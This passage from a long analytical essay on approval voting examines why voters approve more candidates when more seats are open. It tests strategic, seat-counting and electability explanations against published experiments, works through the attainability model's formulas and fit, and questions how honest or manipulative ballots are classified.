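| 13th Ward, 2021 | 2 | 1,920 | 1.07 | 93% |

The totals for mayor are from approval.vote's *St Louis, MO Mayor* (2021) and *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025). Those for the wards, which elect the city's aldermen, are from the same site's *St Louis, MO Alderman* (2021) for the 21st Ward and its pages on the 1st and 13th Wards. The last column follows from the totals if every counted ballot had at least one name ticked. In the 2025 race for mayor, for example, there were 13,963 more approvals than ballots, so at most 13,963 people, or 40%, ticked more than one name.

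If voters took the number of places as their guide, two names should be the usual choice in all five races, but in four of them most voters ticked just one. The 13th Ward is a special case because both candidates were sure to advance, so the ballots made no difference. The explanation could still hold if voters were thinking of the single office at stake, which would make one name the natural number. That is plausible, but we can't draw a clear prediction from the explanation until we know which number voters have in mind.

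In St. Louis, the average number of approvals per ballot also varied a lot between races with the same number of seats. It ranged from 1.07 in a race with two candidates to 1.56 in the 2021 race for mayor, which had four, and it was lower with six candidates than in that mayoral race. Given differences this large, it is hard to attribute all of Fargo's extra 0.6 or 0.7 approvals per ballot to the second seat.

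Averages are also a weak test of whether people follow the number of seats. Voters could average 2.2 names for two seats because most tick exactly two, or because many tick one and the rest tick three or four. Counting how many of Fargo's ballots had one name, two names and so on would distinguish these cases. If voters follow the number of seats, the most common number of names should be one for mayor and two for the commission.

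## The view that more candidates look electable

A voter may like a candidate but not approve them because the candidate seems to have no chance of winning. According to the third explanation, voters consider both how much they like each candidate and how electable that candidate looks, and approve everyone who does well enough on the two together. An extra seat makes every candidate look more electable, so voters approve more of them.

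Under the third explanation, voters judge each candidate separately, and being certain to win counts in a candidate's favour. In strategic voting, by contrast, approving someone who is certain to win gains the voter nothing.

### From referendums to elections

The measure of electability comes from work on referendums. Bowman, Hodge and Yu (2014), in *The potential of iterative voting to solve the separability problem in referendum elections*, studied votes on several proposals at once, where the result a voter wants on one proposal may depend on what happens to the others. Such a vote can produce a combination of results that every voter likes least. Bowman and colleagues proposed repeating the vote so that people could revise their ballots after seeing each result, and they tested the idea on simulated voters. (Grandi, Lang and colleagues, in *Voting behavior in one-shot and iterative multiple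 referenda*, later tried it with people in a laboratory and found that repetition did improve the average payoff. Their hypotheses were not about electability.)

*Modeling People's Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues, 2019) describes how Bowman and colleagues' simulated voters judged which proposals could pass. Each proposal had an attainability, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how far its support is from the half it needs.

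Fairstein and colleagues adapted this to single-winner elections in which each person has one vote. They compared a candidate's share of the vote with 1/m, the average share for m candidates, instead of with a half. They also let voters differ in how they weigh attainability against their own preferences. Each voter then votes for the candidate with the highest combined score.

In 2021, Scheuerman and colleagues extended the model to approval voting with several seats. They added the number of seats to the attainability formula and had the model's voters approve every candidate whose score reached a personal threshold.

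### The formula

The attainability of candidate c is

A(c) = (1/π) · arctan( β · ( s(c)/t − 1/(mk) ) ) + 1/2.

Here s(c) is the number of approvals candidate c has so far and t is the total for all candidates, so s(c)/t is c's share. There are m candidates and k seats, and β measures how strongly the voter reacts to differences in share. The arctangent is always between −π/2 and π/2, so dividing it by π and adding a half gives a result between 0 and 1. A candidate whose share is exactly 1/(mk) has an attainability of one half.

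With one seat, this benchmark is 1/m, where m is the number of candidates, as in Fairstein and colleagues' model. Scheuerman and colleagues divide it by k, the number of seats, because a candidate needs fewer votes to win when there are more seats. With five candidates, the benchmark is 0.2 for one seat, 0.1 for two and 0.067 for three. Each candidate's share stays the same, but every candidate looks better against the lower benchmark.

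The voter then combines attainability with u(c), the candidate's value:

score(c) = (ε + u(c))^α · A(c)^(2 − α).

The constant ε is tiny and is included only to handle candidates with zero value. At α = 0 the voter considers only attainability, and at α = 2 only value. Scheuerman and colleagues set α to 1, so the score is value times attainability. The voter approves every candidate whose score is at least the threshold τ.

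Extra seats can lead voters to approve more candidates because voters approve everyone whose score passes a threshold. If they could choose only the candidate with the highest score, making every candidate look more electable would often not change their vote.

### Scenario B with a threshold

Take a voter in Scenario B, where D is worth 25 cents, B 10, A 5, C 1 and E nothing, and C leads with four of the 16 approvals so far to three for each of the others. The voter has β = 2, α = 1 and a threshold of 0.028, and no ballots are missing. With one seat, A's share of 3/16 is just under the benchmark, so A's attainability is

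(1/π) · arctan(2 × (0.1875 − 0.2)) + 1/2 = 0.492.

Multiplying by A's value of 0.05 gives a score of 0.0246, which is too low for an approval.

| | One seat | Two seats | Three seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainability of A, B, D and E | 0.492 | 0.555 | 0.575 |
| Attainability of C | 0.532 | 0.593 | 0.612 |
| Score of D | 0.1230 | 0.1388 | 0.1439 |
| Score of B | 0.0492 | 0.0555 | 0.0575 |
| Score of A | 0.0246 | 0.0278 | 0.0288 |
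| Score of C | 0.0053 | 0.0059 | 0.0061 |
| Ballot | D, B | D, B | D, B, A |

With two seats, A just misses the threshold, and with three, A just passes it. The voter therefore approves two names when there are one or two seats and three names when there are three seats, in each case one more than the best response.

Most thresholds would not produce this change, because with β = 2, going from one seat to three raises A's score by only 17%, while each candidate of positive value is worth at least twice as much as the next. Of the 201 thresholds from 0 to 0.10 that Scheuerman and colleagues tried, only 27 give a longer ballot for three seats than for one, and none adds more than one name.

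Voters who react more strongly to vote shares are more sensitive to the number of seats. With β = 32, the highest value tested, voters approve more candidates for three seats than for one at 159 of the 201 thresholds. A voter with this β and a threshold of 0.04 approves only D when there is one seat, but D, B and A when there are two. That adds two names, whereas a voter who approved as many candidates as there were seats would add one.

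### Attainability is not a probability

Scheuerman and colleagues describe attainability as the likelihood that a candidate will win, but their formula doesn't give probabilities. With k seats, exactly k candidates win, so the candidates' probabilities should add up to k. In the example, the attainabilities add up to 2.5 for one seat, 2.8 for two and 2.9 for three. With five seats for the five candidates, everyone would be certain to win, but A's attainability would be only 0.59.

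That may not matter in a model of how people think, since voters may not work with real probabilities either. But the way the formula uses k doesn't fit the experiment well. The second seat lowers the benchmark by 0.1 and the third by only 0.033, so for every value of β that Scheuerman and colleagues tried, the second seat raises the attainability of a candidate with three votes at least three times as much as the third. Yet they found a significant difference in ballots between two seats and three, and none between one and two. The fixed order of the elections may have hidden a difference, and the effect on ballots also depends on where voters' thresholds lie, but these results don't support dividing the benchmark by k.

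The formula also handles missing ballots oddly. Scheuerman and colleagues average a candidate's attainability over every total number of approvals the missing ballots could produce, which is 16 to 31 in Scenario B when three are missing. But they keep the candidate's own votes at the current number, as if every new approval went to somebody else, so all candidates look less electable when more ballots are missing. With three seats, the voter in the example would approve A with zero or one ballot missing, but not with three, when A's score drops to 0.0271. Participants' ballots showed no significant change of this kind.

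### Why scoring whole ballots fails

Scheuerman and colleagues also tested a model closer to the one for referendums. In this subset model, the voter scores each of the 32 possible ballots by weighing its attainability against the total value of the candidates on it, then casts the ballot with the highest score. A ballot's attainability is the product of A(c) for every candidate on it and 1 − A(c) for every candidate left off.

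The product makes sense in a referendum, where the voter judges how likely a particular combination of results is. In approval voting, it treats the ballot as a forecast of exactly who will win, so a voter following the model approves likely winners to make the forecast more accurate, even if those candidates have no value to the voter. In Scenario A with one seat, α = 1 and no missing ballots, the recommended ballot includes D, the leader, who has no value to the voter, whatever the value of β.

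The problem is worse with more seats. Adding a candidate with an attainability above one half always raises the product, and it can't lower the total value unless the voter dislikes the candidate. With two or three seats, all five candidates in Scenarios A and B are above one half. At α = 1, the model therefore recommends ticking all five, as it also does at α = 0, but such a ballot has no effect on the election. At α = 2, the model recommends the complete ballot of four names. Scheuerman and colleagues fitted only these three values of α, so the model could never predict a ballot with three names, although most ballots for three seats had exactly three.

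The threshold model avoids this by scoring each candidate separately. It is also easier to imagine a voter using it, because it requires only five scores instead of 32.

However, the published examples of the threshold model don't follow from its formula. For Scenario B with β = 2, Scheuerman and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.007 gives a ballot for D alone, and that 0.001 gives a ballot for D, B and A. Under the formula, 0.007 gives a ballot for D, B and A with one seat, and 0.001 gives a ballot for all four candidates of positive value.

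The examples do fit if each candidate's score comes from applying the subset formula to a ballot that names only that candidate. With one seat, D then scores 0.0075, B 0.0030, A 0.0015 and C 0.0004. Extra seats make it less likely that all the other candidates lose, so A's score falls to 0.0010 with two seats and 0.0009 with three. A voter with a fixed threshold would then tick fewer names as seats were added. If the researchers also used these scores to fit the model, the model would contradict the third explanation.

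### How well the models predict ballots

Scheuerman and colleagues tested five models on Scenarios A and B. Only the threshold and subset models have settings to fit. For each person and number of seats, they fitted these settings to five of the person's six ballots and used them to predict the remaining one, repeating this until they had predicted each ballot once. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the whole ballot.

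| Model | One seat | Two seats | Three seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold model | 58.1% | 68.0% | 67.9% |
| Take the k best | 22.8% | 30.7% | 58.3% |
| Best response | 24.7% | 19.7% | 14.2% |
| Complete ballot | 15.1% | 13.7% | 9.0% |
| Subset model | 13.8% | 16.3% | 7.4% |

The threshold model was the most accurate for every number of seats. Scheuerman and colleagues put its advantage over the runner-up at 57.5% for one seat, 55.0% for two and 14.3% for three. They seem to have divided each gap in accuracy by the threshold model's accuracy, which makes the advantage look smaller than it is. Dividing by the runner-up's accuracy, as is usual, gives 135%, 121% and 16%.

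But most of the models compared with the threshold model were weak. Under "Take the k best", everyone ticks the same number of names, while the researchers adjusted the threshold model to each person. Even without that adjustment, "Take the k best" came within ten percentage points of the threshold model with three seats, a difference of about 31 ballots out of 324.

### What the fitting left untested

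In Scenarios A and B, the threshold model can only predict that each person approves their X favourite candidates. The candidates worth 5, 10 and 25 cents all had three votes, so they looked equally electable and their scores depend only on their values. The candidate worth one cent always scores lower than these three, even when leading. Fitting the model therefore means choosing X for each person, though X may be somewhat lower when ballots are missing.

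The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence on whether voters weigh how much they like a candidate against electability. Participants never had to choose between a candidate they preferred and one they liked slightly less but who had more votes. The closest case was the leader in Scenario B, who was worth one cent, and few people would give up much for a cent.

Scheuerman and colleagues did not test the role of the number of seats, because they fitted β and the threshold separately for each number of seats. Suppose a voter behaves exactly as the second explanation claims, ignoring electability and always ticking as many favourites as there are seats. With β = 2, the model still reproduces all this voter's ballots if the threshold is 0.06 for one seat, 0.04 for two and 0.02 for three. But the third explanation requires the same threshold for all three numbers of seats.

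A voter who ticks their three favourites however many seats there are also fits the model perfectly, with β = 2 and a threshold of 0.02. We therefore can't tell from high accuracy whether voters respond to electability, follow the number of seats or have a fixed habit.

The researchers could have tested the role of seats with their existing data, because everyone had voted in one-seat elections first. If the third explanation is right, the settings that fit a person's one-seat ballots should also predict that person's later ballots, and do so better than a version of the model that leaves the benchmark at 1/m. Learning during the experiment would complicate this test, but the test could still show that the formula is wrong.

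The researchers tried 32 values of β and 201 thresholds, or 6,432 combinations, but many of these predict the same five ballots. For three seats and β = 2, for example, 42 different thresholds fit a voter who always ticks their three favourites. The fitted values are therefore weak evidence of how a voter was thinking.

Testing the model on a ballot that was not used to fit it protects against the worst overfitting, so the accuracy figures are meaningful as predictions. But five ballots is not much data. Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues had up to 20 votes from each person in an earlier version of their work, *Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (2018). Their model scored 0.84 on the votes used to fit it and 0.76 on votes held back, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines two measures of accuracy. They warned that even this much data was sparse.

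The most important missing comparison is with a prediction that people will repeat their usual ballot. This method would find how many names a person most often ticked on the other five ballots and predict that they would tick that many favourites on the sixth. In Scenarios A and B, the threshold model does little more than this. Fairstein and colleagues set a higher standard in 2019, when they compared their model with a machine-learning program that used, among other things, how often each person had voted for their first, second and third choice. Without a similar comparison, it is unclear whether attainability improves predictions of approval ballots.

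### What the model still achieves

The results show that individual voters are fairly predictable. With one or two seats, no rule that treated everybody alike predicted votes nearly as well as the threshold model, so any explanation of the extra ticks must allow for lasting differences between people. Predictions were less accurate for one seat, perhaps because people were still settling on a way to vote.

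The model also makes the third explanation precise enough to test. For a given β and threshold, it predicts which candidate a voter will add next and how many seats there must be before the voter does so.

The evidence that electability matters is better for elections where each person has a single vote. In 2018, Fairstein and colleagues used data from 595 people who voted in elections with three candidates after seeing a poll. Voters earned 10 cents if their favourite won, 5 if their second choice won and nothing if the third did. The polls varied, so a voter's favourite was often not the candidate who looked most electable.

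When the poll showed their second choice leading and their favourite next, participants had no financial reason to abandon the favourite, but they gave 706 of 1,616 votes to the second choice. A model of voters who maximise their expected earnings predicts none of these votes, while the model based on attainability predicts about two-thirds of them.

The 2019 study compared several models on four sets of data, with up to 40 votes per person. The attainability model made the fewest errors overall, although in one set it was not significantly better than a version with the weights fixed at α = 1. In the two sets that Fairstein and colleagues collected, it was the best model for 129 participants, and a simpler rule was best for 120. Under the simpler rule, people vote for their favorite among the few candidates leading the poll. Replacing attainability with each candidate's actual probability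 of winning did not improve the predictions, so the exact shape of the formula may not matter much.

These experiments make it plausible that people approve candidates partly because the candidates look electable. But all the elections had a single winner, so the experiments can't show whether candidates look more electable when more seats are open. Researchers could test this directly by showing participants the same tally with one, two or three seats open and asking how likely each candidate is to win.

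## Where the three explanations predict different ballots

Suppose five candidates compete for three seats, and a voter likes them in exactly the order everyone expects them to finish. A strategic voter who follows the pairwise rule for large elections ticks the top three. A voter who ticks as many names as there are seats ticks the same three. If the voter ticks candidates who are both likeable and electable, the top three score highest, and a suitable threshold gives the same ballot. With a fourth seat, the fourth candidate is the next name to add under all three explanations.

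Even a complete record of this voter's ballots wouldn't show which explanation is right. Real elections probably have many voters like this, because the candidates who win tend to be the ones most voters prefer.

The same problem affects Scenarios A and B of the paid experiment, where only three candidates were worth more than a cent. With three seats, 58.3% of ballots were for exactly those three. These voters may have ticked as many names as there were seats, but they may also tick three names in every election, or tick everyone worth more than a cent. Their ballots also fit the threshold model. The only explanation they don't fit is an exact best response, which had two names.

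In their 2020 paper on heuristic strategies, Scheuerman and colleagues concluded from these ballots that voters tended to approve as many candidates as there were seats. A year later, they called the same idea "refuted" because it predicted the ballots well only when there were three seats, the number at which the rules overlap most.

To separate the explanations, we need elections in which they recommend different ballots:

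| Election | Extra approvals pay | Seats as a guide | More candidates look electable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral leader, one to three seats | two names throughout | one, two, then three names | the same or more names |
| Scenarios A and B, two seats, some ballots go missing | one name, then two | two names throughout | the same or fewer names |
| Three seats, only two liked candidates | two names, if the vote can matter | three names | at most two names |
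| Tastes opposed to the electorate's, more seats | fewer names | more names | the same or more names |

### The seats change but the best ballot doesn't

In the neutral-leader scenario, D was worth 20 cents to the participant, C 15 and A 10, while B and E were worth nothing. B had four votes and the others had three each. The table gives the expected earnings from each of three ballots when no ballots are missing, and the share of people who cast the complete ballot.

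| Ballot | One seat | Two seats | Three seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10¢ | 20¢ | 28.33¢ |
| D, C | **11.67¢** | **23.33¢** | **35¢** |
| D, C, A (complete) | 11.25¢ | 22.5¢ | 33.75¢ |
| Share casting the complete ballot | 44.2% | 56% | 81.5% |

With three seats, for example, a ballot for D alone elects B and D and leaves A, C and E to draw lots for the last seat. That result is worth about 28.3 cents on average. Adding C to the ballot elects B, C and D, for 35 cents. Adding A as well creates a four-way tie for the three seats, worth 33.75 cents on average.

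A strategic voter would tick D and C every time. But of the 54 people voting to fill three seats, 44 cast the complete ballot and only five ticked D and C.

The worse ballot was almost nine times as common as the better one. A defender of the first explanation could argue that nobody notices a difference of about a cent, but that would only explain a more or less random choice between the two ballots. Adding A also costs more with each extra seat, so if people make fewer mistakes when mistakes are expensive, they should have added A less readily as the number of seats grew.

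The explanation still fails if we use the best responses that Scheuerman and colleagues published. A voter following them would have approved A when one or two seats were being filled, but not when three were.

A better defence is that people didn't trust the tally. They had just voted in one-seat elections with missing ballots, and may have treated every tally as provisional. If one more person had yet to vote, the complete ballot would be best for three seats, at 32.1 cents against 31.9, while D and C would still be best for one and two seats. But a gain of 0.2 cents poorly explains a rise of 25 percentage points, and it doesn't explain why most people already cast the complete ballot with two seats.

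This result counts against the idea that voters work out what they will gain from an extra approval. It counts less against a looser version, in which voters have learned that more seats usually leave room to approve more candidates and apply this rule without checking whether it holds.

The second explanation fits the change from two seats to three. If the whole rise came from people who tick as many names as there are seats, they would make up about a quarter of participants, a share that also fits Scenarios A and B. The second explanation doesn't account for the rise from one seat to two, since these people would tick one name and then two, never three. But everyone voted in the one-seat elections first, so that rise may come from practice.

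The third explanation also predicts more complete ballots as seats are added, but it seems to overpredict how many people cast them with two seats. In Scenarios A and B with three seats, about 67% of ballots included the candidate worth 5 cents and everyone worth more. Under the threshold model, all those voters would also approve a 10-cent candidate with the same number of votes in a two-seat election. That candidate's attainability is above a half with two seats and can't exceed one with three, so doubling the value always offsets the lower attainability. At least 67% of people should therefore have cast the complete ballot for the neutral leader with two seats, but 56% did. This is only a mild problem for the explanation, because the two groups were different people and the gap could easily be chance.

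### The best ballot changes but the seats don't

In Scenarios A and B with two seats, the best response is to tick one name when no ballots are missing and two when some are, but participants did not change their votes significantly. That fits the second explanation better than the first, because a person who ticks as many names as there are seats has no reason to vote differently when ballots are missing.

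However, participants had little reason to react. With one missing ballot, the second name adds 0.2 cents in Scenario A and 0.1 in Scenario B. With three missing, it adds 0.4 and 0.3. The full change in incentive is larger, because the second name costs about 2 cents when no ballots are missing. But few people were avoiding that cost. Ballots with two or three names and complete ballots together made up 84.4% of the total, so at most 15.6% had a single name and could have gained a second. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the first explanation.

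Missing ballots mattered more in the disliked-candidate scenario, where D cost the participant a dollar and E paid 25 cents. With one seat and no missing ballots, ticking E alone earns 25 cents for certain, while ticking everyone except D earns 12.5 cents on average. With three missing ballots, ticking E alone loses 0.4 cents on average, while ticking everyone except D earns 2.9 cents.

People's votes moved in the same direction, from approving only E towards approving everyone except D. Counting seats can't explain this, because there was one seat throughout. Nor can the threshold model, which gives C a score of almost zero because C is worth nothing. Practice may account for part of the change, but this evidence for the first explanation is stronger than the evidence against it from Scenarios A and B.

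The student experiment allows a similar comparison. All 63 students in the three-seat group voted in the same four elections, and the best response varied:

| Election, three seats | A best response | Students casting it |
|---|---|---|
| Worthless leader | B, E | 15 |
| One-cent leader | B, E | 14 |
| Two leaders far ahead | E | 19 |
| Disliked leader | A, B, E | 17 |

In all four elections, the best response in the table was also the most common ballot. A student who always ticked three favourites would have chosen A, B and E each time. Scheuerman and colleagues found that only ten students chose that ballot when two leaders were far ahead. The two leaders were certain to win seats and ties were broken alphabetically, so voting for B as well as E would have given the last seat to B, who was worth 15 cents less than E.

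Electability can explain why ballots were short in that election, since the students' favourites were far behind. It can't explain why approving A, B and E became the most common ballot when the leader was disliked, because those three had as many votes as in the election with the worthless leader, and a slightly smaller share of the total.

These results only modestly favour the first explanation. Thirteen students voted for A, B and E with the worthless leader and 17 did with the disliked one, so few people changed their votes. The students weren't paid for the results, although that makes it more surprising that the best ballots were the most common.

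### When a worthless candidate deserves a vote

The explanations also predict different ballots in the paid experiment's disliked-candidate scenario when there are several seats. With two seats and no missing ballots, ticking the two favourites, E and B, is worth −5 cents because it leaves D in a three-way tie for the second seat. Ticking E and the worthless C instead keeps D out and earns 25 cents, as does ticking everyone except D.

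With two seats, the 38% to 50% of participants who cast a best response therefore all ticked a candidate who was worth nothing to them. Neither a rule of ticking favourites nor the threshold model predicts such votes, so at least some people vote to keep a candidate out.

With three seats, only about a fifth of ballots were best responses, and most of the rest had three names. Yet the four-name best response was worth 14 cents more than voting for the three favourites, a difference more than ten times the largest one in the neutral-leader scenario. In one respect, this is stronger evidence against the first explanation than the neutral-leader scenario is, because the lost money can't be dismissed as too small to notice.

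A mixture of the first two explanations may fit better. Some people may decide to tick as many names as there are seats and then choose those names strategically. This works with two seats, because ticking E and C is enough to keep D out, but with three seats no three-name ballot is as good as the four-name one. The dissertation chapter *Heuristics and Biases in Approval Voting* reports that some people with two seats ticked just C and E, but it doesn't say how many. The mixture doesn't explain the votes for the neutral leader with two seats, where 56% of people ticked three names.

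### More seats than liked candidates

In the dominated scenario with three seats, only A and E were worth anything to the participant. Someone who takes "elect three" as an instruction to tick three names would have to tick a worthless candidate too. But 62.3% of ballots had only A and E ticked and another 20.4% were blank, so at most 17.3% had three names ticked.

In most of these elections, approving a third candidate would not have lowered the participant's earnings, because nothing the participant did could change them when no ballots or only one were missing. The result therefore rules out the literal version of the second explanation for most voters.

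The explanation can still be right if people stop when they run out of candidates they like. This version still predicts longer ballots in Scenarios A and B, but it is harder to test, because a person who votes this way casts the complete ballot whenever there are at least as many seats as liked candidates. In the disliked-candidate and neutral-leader cases with three seats, for instance, both rules give the same three names.

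The first explanation comes through this test unharmed, because approving A and E was the best response whenever the vote could matter.

The one-seat and two-seat versions of the scenario fit the third explanation less well. In those versions, candidates worth 5, 10 and 25 cents were three votes behind two leaders worth nothing, but 44.2% of ballots still named all three trailing candidates. This suggests that many voters care little about vote shares, which would correspond to a low β in the threshold model.

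With β = 2 and one seat, the attainability of the 5-cent candidate falls only from 0.49 in Scenario B to 0.43 here, so a voter might well keep ticking that candidate. With β = 32, it falls from 0.38 to 0.09. But extra seats also have little effect on a voter with β = 2. The model can explain why people stuck with hopeless candidates, or why extra seats have a large effect on ballots, but it can't easily explain both in the same voters.

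### Voters who disagree with the electorate

The three explanations differ most for voters who rank the candidates in the reverse of their expected order of finish. Under the pairwise rule that Laslier and Van der Straeten derived, such a voter approves fewer candidates with each extra seat. A voter who follows the number of seats approves more, and under the third explanation the ballot can only stay the same or grow.

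No published experiment seems to have tested this. Zurich's election always fills seven seats, so it can't show what happens when the number changes. Gerber, Morton and Rietz ran perhaps the closest experiment, in *Minority Representation in Multimember Districts*, using elections for two seats with two majority candidates and one minority candidate. They compared straight voting, where a voter can give each candidate at most one vote, with cumulative voting, where a voter can give several votes to one candidate. Minority candidates won significantly more seats under cumulative voting. But when minority voters saw a big difference between the two majority candidates, they were more likely to split their votes, and their own candidate won fewer seats.

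These minority voters are the kind the test requires, and their vote-splitting suggests that they cared which majority candidate won. But Gerber and colleagues changed the voting rule, not the number of seats.

A similar election with three candidates would be enough to test the prediction. Suppose P has five votes, Q four and R three, and three people have yet to vote, each tossing a coin for every candidate. A participant earns $2 if R wins a seat, $1 if Q does and nothing for P. The expected earnings are:

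| Ballot | One seat | Two seats |
|---|---|---|
| R | 52¢ | **$1.66** |
| R, Q | **66¢** | $1.52 |

With one seat, P is the front-runner, so a strategic voter approves both Q and R. With two seats, P is fairly safe and Q is R's main rival for the second seat, so the strategic voter approves only R. A voter who approves as many candidates as there are seats does the opposite, going from R alone to R and Q. With either number of seats, the better of these two ballots is worth about 13 cents more than the other, a difference much easier to notice than the fractions of a cent at stake in most of the paid elections.

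Half the participants would have to start with two seats to avoid the problem of practice. If ballots were shorter with two seats, that would count against the second and third explanations. If they were longer, that would be strong evidence against the first, but the other two would still be hard to tell apart. To separate those, the experimenters could change the tally while keeping the number of seats and the payments the same. A voter who considers only the number of seats would ignore the new tally, while a voter who cares about electability might drop a candidate who had fallen far behind.

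## What paid voting experiments can and cannot show about sincere and strategic ballots

An experiment like the one with P, Q and R works only if the researchers know how much each candidate is worth to each voter. In a real election they can only ask voters, as the researchers in Zurich did, but in a paid experiment they set the values themselves. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, set out the theory behind this method, called induced value theory. It assumes that people prefer more money to less, so a participant who earns $2 if R wins a seat and $1 if Q does should want R elected more than Q.

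Researchers who know exactly how much each candidate is worth to a voter can work out that voter's best response. In a small election, they often can't do this from a ranking alone. In Scenario B with one seat, a voter earned 25 cents if D won and 10 cents if B won, and the best response was to tick only D. If B had been worth 14 cents, the ranking would have been the same, but the best response would have been to tick both D and B.

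Payments also give everyone the same preferences. If researchers then randomly assign voters to fill two seats or three, as in the neutral-leader scenario, a clear difference between the two groups' ballots is evidence that the number of seats affects how people vote, but it doesn't explain why.

To explain why people vote as they do, researchers have to test theories, and an experiment never tests only the theory. As Smith (2002) points out in *Method in Experiment*, researchers also assume that the payments are adequate, the participants are suitable and the instructions are clear. If people miss the best response, they may not be voting strategically, they may have misunderstood the lottery, or they may have thought that a cent wasn't worth the effort.

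### Different motives, same ballot

In a one-seat election, a strategic voter can usually find a best response that is also sincere, so sincere ballots are not evidence against strategic voting. The best data on this from paid experiments are in *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* (Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues, 2010), which reports 23 sessions with 734 participants in France and Canada.

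Five candidates, A to E, stood for one seat. Their positions were 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20. The researchers gave each participant a position on the same line and paid them 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus their distance from the winner. A voter at 11 would get 19 if C won and 10 if A won. Participants voted four times in a row under each rule and saw the scores after every election. At the end, the researchers paid everyone for the same randomly drawn election.

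All the groups voted under two familiar rules that give each person one vote, one with a single round and the other with a runoff. Six groups of 21 people then each held four elections by approval voting, producing 504 approval ballots. The table shows how often two models predicted people's choices correctly. The strategic model assumes that voters correctly foresee the scores, and for approval voting it is the pairwise rule for one seat.

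| Election in the series | Sincere model, one vote each | Strategic model, one vote each | Strategic model, approval voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 68.7% | 53.8% | 86.7% |
| Second | 54.8% | 64.2% | 88.3% |
| Third | 48.7% | 74.6% | 86.7% |
| Fourth | 44.7% | 86.7% | 87.4% |

The first two columns of results are good evidence of strategic voting. A sincere voter with one vote always picks the nearest candidate, but over four elections people increasingly voted for one with a better chance of winning.

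The approval column is much weaker evidence for the strategic model, even though the fit looks better there. Suppose C is leading, B is second, and every voter ticks the two nearest candidates without looking at the scores. The strategic model makes 102 definite predictions about the 21 voters in such an election, and 91 of them (89%) would be correct, a slightly higher share than with the real voters. Most of the errors would concern voters on the far right, who should also tick C to keep B out, and voters in the centre, who should tick only C.

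This comparison is realistic, because C won 19 of the 24 approval elections and participants ticked about 1.8 names on average. The model was as accurate in the first approval election as in the fourth, even though nobody had seen an approval result before the first. People may have guessed who would lead, since they had already voted eight times with the same candidates under the other rules. But a habit of ticking two names would explain the steady accuracy equally well.

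Almost all the ballots were sincere. Van der Straeten and colleagues checked every pair of candidates on every ballot and found that voters had approved the worse candidate but not the better one in only 78 of 5,040 pairs, or 1.5%. If people had tossed a coin for each candidate, the figure would have been about 25%, so they understood which results paid them more. But most voters had six sincere ballots to choose from, so, as the researchers note, sincerity doesn't predict 98.5% of behaviour.

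Researchers can detect strategy only in choices where a strategic voter and a sincere one would vote differently. Van der Straeten and colleagues examined such choices under the rules that give each voter one vote. In single-round elections, voters near the ends of the line took the strategic option in at least 80% of these cases. In runoff elections, voters at positions 4 to 7 and 13 to 16 did so in only 17 of 91. Many of them would have had to abandon a favourite that was doing well in the first round to help a candidate with a better chance of beating their least favourite reach the second. The researchers conclude that people vote strategically when the reasoning is simple and use rules of thumb when it isn't. Extra seats make the reasoning harder, so people who vote strategically for one seat may not do so for three.

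But elections with several seats also make strategy easier to detect, because a voter's best response sometimes has a gap, which means approving one candidate while skipping another they like more. Someone who just ticks their favourites would never do this, so if such ballots were common where the pairwise rule recommends them, they would be hard to explain as habit.

### One set of ballots, several verdicts

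Whether people voted honestly in the experiments with several seats depends heavily on the definition of honesty. In the student experiment, 64 of 516 ballots (12.4%) were complete, meaning that the voter approved every candidate with a positive value. Scheuerman and colleagues inferred that most students had tried to manipulate the result. They granted that their standard might be too restrictive, especially when some candidates are worth far more than others, but kept it because much of the theory of approval voting assumes that people vote this way.

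The 2021 paper on the paid experiment uses both standards. Its abstract reports that people "generally manipulate their vote", while its results section reports that most people vote sincerely. Both statements describe the same ballots. Here are the figures for Scenarios A and B together:

| Standard | Ballots that meet it | Possible ballots that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 13% | 1 of 32 |
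| The voter's one, two or three favourites | 78% | 3 of 32 |
| Sincere | 91% | 6 of 32 |
| Best response | 20% | 1 of 32 |

Scheuerman and colleagues give a figure of 78% for sincere voting in their 2021 paper. This seems to leave out complete ballots, which are also sincere. Adding them gives the 91% reported on their poster.

By the first standard, 87% of the ballots were manipulated, and by the third, at most 9% were. The third standard is easy to meet, but only 19% of randomly chosen ballots would meet it. The result therefore shows that participants could read the payments and didn't skip valuable candidates by accident, but it can't show that they were naive about the tally.

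The best-response standard has the opposite weakness. A participant who tried to vote strategically but slightly miscalculated the lottery would fail it, while someone who always approved one candidate would often pass in the one-seat elections. The share of strategic voters could therefore be above or below 20%. Researchers learn more by checking whether the same people change their ballots when the best response changes.

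### What happens if every candidate pays a cent more

A deeper problem with the complete-ballot standard is that it depends on where the experimenter sets zero. In Scenario B, E paid nothing, so the complete ballot was for A, B, C and D. If every candidate paid one cent more, E would pay a cent and the complete ballot would include all five candidates, even though nothing that matters to the result would have changed.

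To prove this, suppose the experimenter adds the same amount a to every candidate's payment. Every possible committee W has exactly k members, so its new value is

Σ (u(c) + a) = u(W) + ka, summed over every c in W.

Now take any ballot b, and let p(W) be the probability that W wins if the participant casts b. The ballot's new expected value is

Σ p(W) · (u(W) + ka) = Σ p(W) · u(W) + ka,

because the probabilities add up to one. Every ballot therefore gains the same amount, ka, and a ballot that was best before is still best. The candidates' ranking is the same too, so the sincere ballots don't change either. Only the complete ballot does.

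The argument works only if the number of seats is fixed, because if voters could leave a seat empty, an extra cent for each winner would give them a reason to fill it.

Taking money away has a more striking effect. The table shows Scenario B with three seats and no missing ballots.

| | Original payments | One cent more | Two cents less |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5¢ | 6¢ | 3¢ |
| B | 10¢ | 11¢ | 8¢ |
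| C | 1¢ | 2¢ | −1¢ |
| D | 25¢ | 26¢ | 23¢ |
| E | 0 | 1¢ | −2¢ |
| Best response | D, B (36¢) | D, B (39¢) | D, B (30¢) |
| Complete ballot | A, B, C, D | all five | A, B, D |

An experimenter could lower each candidate's payoff by two cents and give each participant six cents before the election. Participants would then end up with the same money as in the original version, whoever won. If they also voted as they did in the real experiment, 58.3% of the three-seat ballots in Scenarios A and B would count as complete, instead of 9.0%. Most of the voters classed as manipulators would be reclassified as truthful only because the same money was paid in a different way.

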